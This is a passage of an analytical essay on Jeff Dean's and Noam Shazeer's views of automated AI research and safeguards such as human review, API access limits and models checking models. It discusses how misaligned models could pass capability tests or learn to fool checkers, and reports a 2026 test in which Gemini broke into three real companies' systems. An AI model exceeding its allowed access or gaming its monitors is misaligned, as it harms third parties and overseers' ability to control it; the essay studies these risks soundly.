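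Those findings are compatible because faster experiments don't necessarily create a closed feedback loop. If AI writes experimental code ten times faster, researchers can run more experiments, but they may still spend months choosing among the results, combining improvements and training the final model. The loop closes only when each better model speeds up the whole process of making the next one. An intelligence explosion also requires gains large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

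Experts disagree about whether partial automation will lead to full automation. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The findings on Gemini 4 fit both views, since components would be automated first in either case.

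Dean's hedged forecast from December 2024 has held up. Within the two years he gave, researchers have made a lot of progress on systems that write and run experiments. His hope for a search 100 times faster is still unconfirmed, and Google's finding on Gemini 4 suggests that any such gain has not yet extended to the whole research process.

### The 2027 forecast and Discovery Loop

In his July 2026 interview at Startup School, Dean forecast that in 2027 AI would automatically break problems into parts and run loops of experiments on them. AlphaEvolve could already run such loops in 2025, after people had chosen a problem and written a program to score the answers, so the new part is having AI choose the sub-problems. A fair test would be to give a model a broad goal, such as making training cheaper, and see whether it can divide up the work, design its own experiments and produce an improvement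 that a research team adopts.

The following month Dean left Google to build systems of this kind at Discovery Loop. He founded the company with Ghemawat, Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Google agreed to be its cloud provider, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). According to its website, Discovery Loop wants to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, examining the results and refining the approach. The company is starting with machine-learning research and plans to use the results to improve its own technology before moving on to other fields. It believes its method can work on any problem in science and engineering with "measurable outcomes", which is roughly the condition that made AlphaEvolve possible.

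In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on December 2 that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people. It had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", and he wrote that "we're starting to close the loop". But he didn't say how many of the loops had improved anything. At Shazeer's 2% success rate, 5,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes.

Dean also wrote that his team's productivity per person was at least ten times what it had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he didn't name. Even if that is accurate, AI may not account for all of the difference. A small group of exceptional engineers with plenty of computing power and no old systems to maintain would probably outperform a large company per person even without AI. High output per person also doesn't guarantee fast research, because a team of 43 can be very efficient and still wait months for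 a large training run.

Shazeer also left Google, for OpenAI, in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that month that he had not said publicly why he was leaving. OpenAI has since hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Google would have been fine if automated research had taken another decade, but Dean's own company, Discovery Loop, depends much more on the timing. He made his forecast for 2027 only a month before the company launched, so he may have been partly describing what he planned to build. He probably knows more about the obstacles than almost any outside forecaster, but he also has a strong financial reason to believe that he can overcome them soon.

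## Dean's and Shazeer's views on risk and safeguards

After his argument about an intelligence explosion, Patel asked about mistakes. He said that if Google trained Gemini 3 badly and it spread misinformation, Google could fix the training. A mistake would be much harder to undo, he said, if the AI that set off a fast feedback loop was pursuing a different objective from the one its developers intended, and the loop ended with millions of copies of a programmer as good as Dean. Shazeer agreed that developers have to be "more and more careful" as systems become more powerful.

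Dean replied that some people think AI will be so much better than humans at everything that it will overwhelm them, while others think it will be amazing and nobody needs to worry. He put himself "somewhere in the middle". He said people at both extremes tend to assume that AI will develop along its own path, whereas he wanted to "shape and steer" how society deploys it. That criticism is fair to the optimists he described but less fair to the worriers, many of whom want governments to slow or stop AI development.

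Dean named three harms: misinformation, automated hacking, and a future in which "the computer will take over". People cause the first two by misusing AI, while the AI itself would cause the third. Dean thought policy and technical safeguards could steer the world away from all three.

### The paper Dean cited

Dean referred Patel to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, a paper he had just published with eight co-authors, including the computer scientists David Patterson and John Hennessy. The paper also rejects two extremes, but they are laissez-faire and government overregulation. In the interview, Dean described both of the extremes he rejected as laissez-faire.

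The paper is mostly about getting more good out of AI. It proposes 18 milestones, among them a smartphone tutor for every child, an assistant that takes over nurses' paperwork, and a tool that checks news drafts for errors. Whoever reaches a milestone would win a prize of at least $1 million, paid for by technologists who became rich from computing. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that existing laws might handle 80% to 90% of the policy problems. They want governments to apply those laws first and write new rules for the gaps. Where AI runs a power grid, for example, they want safety testing, backups and fail-safes.

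The paper hardly discusses loss of control. It sets AGI aside, adding only that progress toward it may accelerate both the benefits and the risks. It comes closest in warning that huge numbers of interacting AI agents may behave unexpectedly and trust one another too readily, and in calling for ways to look inside a model and tell whether it is lying. One of its 18 milestones is a workable procedure for auditing AI, because current proposals are vague about who should do an audit and which tests to run. None of the milestones concerns an AI that helps build its successor. The paper therefore supports Dean's view that people can influence how AI is used, but it offers little guidance on Patel's scenario.

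Dean's colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed that scenario soon afterward, in a 145-page safety strategy published in April 2025. The strategy listed misalignment and deliberate misuse among four main areas of risk, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). DeepMind considered it plausible that automated research would start a runaway feedback loop and leave people very little time to notice problems and react.

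### Safety as an engineering problem

Dean called preventing an AI takeover "an engineering problem" and compared it to writing aircraft software, a risky task with "a pretty good record". Patel objected that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of computing power and gets version 1000 back a couple of years later. Engineers certify a fixed aircraft design, whereas an AI feedback loop keeps changing the design after it has been tested.

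Dean could have answered that developers should certify every version before it helps build the next one. But in Patel's example, where the time between jumps shrinks from six months to one, a two-month safety check would lengthen the first interval by a third and triple the last. Companies would be most tempted to skip the check when progress was fastest.

Aircraft engineers also start from a specification of what the software must do. Developers train a neural network instead of writing out its behavior, so they have no equivalent document to check it against. Even with a specification, engineers can make serious mistakes. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX acted on faulty sensor readings and contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane worldwide. Aviation's safety record depends on regulators with that power as well as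 on careful engineers. Dean mentioned policy but didn't say who should have the power to take an AI model out of use.

He acknowledged that safety was "not an easy problem by any means", but maintained that it was possible to make these systems safe. Holding that view doesn't commit him to predicting that Google, or anyone else, will do so in time.

### A person in charge

Patel asked Dean and Shazeer to imagine "a million evil Jeff Deans", which he thought might be worse than any other risk short of nuclear war. Dean joked, "Where do we get the training data?" Patel then asked what they would want to be sure of, and which test they would run, before letting Gemini 4 help with AI research. He pointed out that AI would eventually write much of the code for the checking tools too.

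Neither Dean nor Shazeer named a test. Dean said a human would still be in charge. The system would explore research ideas and report its results, and people would decide whether to put a new learning algorithm into the core code. He wanted the benefits of a system that improves itself "with human oversight", rather than one that does so with nobody watching.

The value of this safeguard depends on how much the person can follow. A team that spends 40 hours a week reviewing ten proposed changes has four hours for each. If AI produced changes 100 times faster, the team would have 2.4 minutes for each. Dean's plan would require less review, because people would see only the changes that had already done well in experiments. At Shazeer's 2% success rate, 1,000 ideas would produce about 20 successes, and the team could spend two hours on each. But the reviewers would be relying on AI-written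 experiments and tests to choose those 20. Patel raised this concern, and Dean's answer didn't address it.

People also tend to trust AI too much, as Cuéllar and colleagues warn, even when its output is only partly right. A reviewer who has approved 500 good changes in a row will probably look less closely at the next one. People decide whether to adopt a result after the experiment, so their decision can't prevent harm that an AI does while running it.

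Dean could have pointed to the capability thresholds for machine-learning research that Google had first published in May 2024, but they would have answered only part of Patel's question. A capability threshold shows whether a model is good enough at research to be dangerous. Patel also wanted to know whether Google could trust the model, and a test of research skill would not show that, since a very capable model with the wrong objective could pass it.

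### Control over access

Dean's next safeguard was to offer a model only through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software use the model without a copy of it. The developer can then see how people use it and "put some boundaries on what it can do". Patel moved on to lighter topics without challenging this.

It works reasonably well against misuse by customers, because a developer can refuse a request or close an account. Google has since used a strict version of it. גינזבורג (2026) reported on the Israeli site ynet, in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, that Google at first limited Gemini 4 Argon to security experts and selected partners. Google's safety report on Argon also lists monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and a trusted-access program.

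Patel's scenario, however, begins inside Google, where a new Gemini writes the training code for the next one, possibly before any customer has used it. Google can record what such a model does, but it has to choose to monitor its own researchers' projects as closely as it monitors outside users, and to accept any delay. If something goes wrong, there is no outside account to close. Google also loses control over access if someone steals a copy of the model. The Argon report has a separate section on AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned, so Google evidently no longer relies on customer safeguards alone.

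Shazeer was warier of restrictions than Dean. He wanted to close off "as few parts of the space as we can" and mostly let people do what they liked with the models. He made an exception for anyone who would use one to create a million evil software engineers. "I'm against that," he said, and Dean agreed. Limits on customers address that kind of deliberate misuse, but not the problem Patel had asked about, which was AI that turns out evil because its training went wrong.

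### Models that check models

Shazeer put most of his hope in the idea that "analyzing text seems to be easier than generating text." If so, language models can check the output of other language models for anything dangerous. He believed this would solve many of the problems of controlling AI. He also saw a commercial reason to get good at it, since safety concerns often limit what a company can release.

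His premise is clearly true of some tasks. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, however long it took to solve. A model can usually recognize an insult or a request for help with a crime, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In each case, the checker has a standard for what counts as a mistake and all the information it needs to apply it.

Finding a flaw that someone has hidden is much harder, because a checker has to rule out every weakness in a large program before declaring it safe, while an attacker needs to plant only one. Machine-learning code is especially difficult to check because, by Shazeer's own account, most bugs in it have no visible effect. A deliberate flaw could therefore look like an ordinary one or not show up at all.

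Checkers may also share the blind spots of the models they check. If two checkers each miss 5% of dangerous outputs and their mistakes are independent, 0.25% will get past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same outputs, the second adds nothing. Cuéllar and colleagues note that people and AI tend to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to keep a human reviewer as well.

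The same paper warns of another way checking can fail. If tools for detecting fake images became public, forgers would use them to revise each fake until it passed. The paper proposes letting only international organizations hold the tools. Training can cause the same problem without a forger. A model rewarded whenever a checker approves its work may learn to do good work, or it may learn to produce whatever the checker fails to catch. Shazeer's method is therefore more trustworthy when developers keep some checkers out of training and use them only for testing.

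### Gemini's security tests in 2026

In May 2026 Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models before release, had asked it to retrieve information from a fictional company. That company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real. Google said that the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

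Google's judgment is plausible. On the published facts, Gemini was pursuing its assigned goal, not a hidden objective of the kind Patel feared, but was wrong about where it was. The causes also fit Dean's view of safety as engineering. People chose a bad name and left a connection open, and Irregular says it has fixed the known problems.

Dean's safeguards did not prevent the break-ins, though. The test took place before release, so limits on customers were irrelevant, and nobody had yet had to decide whether to adopt a result. Gemini's own judgment ended each incident, but only after it had broken in. When Dean listed automated hacking among the dangers in his interview with Patel, he was talking about what people might use the models for, but in May 2026 nobody involved wanted to attack a real company.

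The aftermath compares poorly with aviation, where investigators publish their findings on serious accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular told Google and three other labs in late July that their models had breached real systems, and it regards all the breaches as one issue. The labs disclosed them separately. Google was last, confirming its incidents on September 18 after a newspaper had reported them. Google had thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

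Google's documentation now covers loss of control at length, with about 30 pages on it in the Argon safety report of October 2026, including an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. The report also finds that humans remain involved in AI research, which is consistent with what Dean promised. But that may be because the models can't yet do the research without them, and Dean's safeguard will face a harder test when they can. Meanwhile, Google's models are getting better at the skills that caused trouble in May. On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a successor to Argon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks.

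### Dean's other public positions

Dean made his best-known earlier statement on AI risk on Google's behalf. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left the company in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, Dean told the *New York Times* that Google remained committed to "a responsible approach to A.I." He said the company was continually learning to understand emerging risks, which he didn't specify, while also "innovating boldly".

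Later that month Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There is no confirmed report that Dean signed it, or that he signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. This isn't evidence that he opposed either one, since people also leave letters unsigned because they dislike the wording, because of their position, or because nobody asked them.

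Dean was more outspoken about government use of AI. In February 2026 he wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and discourages free expression. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March, Dean joined several dozen Google and OpenAI employees in signing, as individuals, a court brief that supported Anthropic. They argued that as long as the law barely covers such uses, developers' own limits are an important protection against catastrophic misuse.

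This is the safeguard Dean had described to Patel, in which the developer sets limits on what customers can do. In this case, the customer has far more power than the developer.
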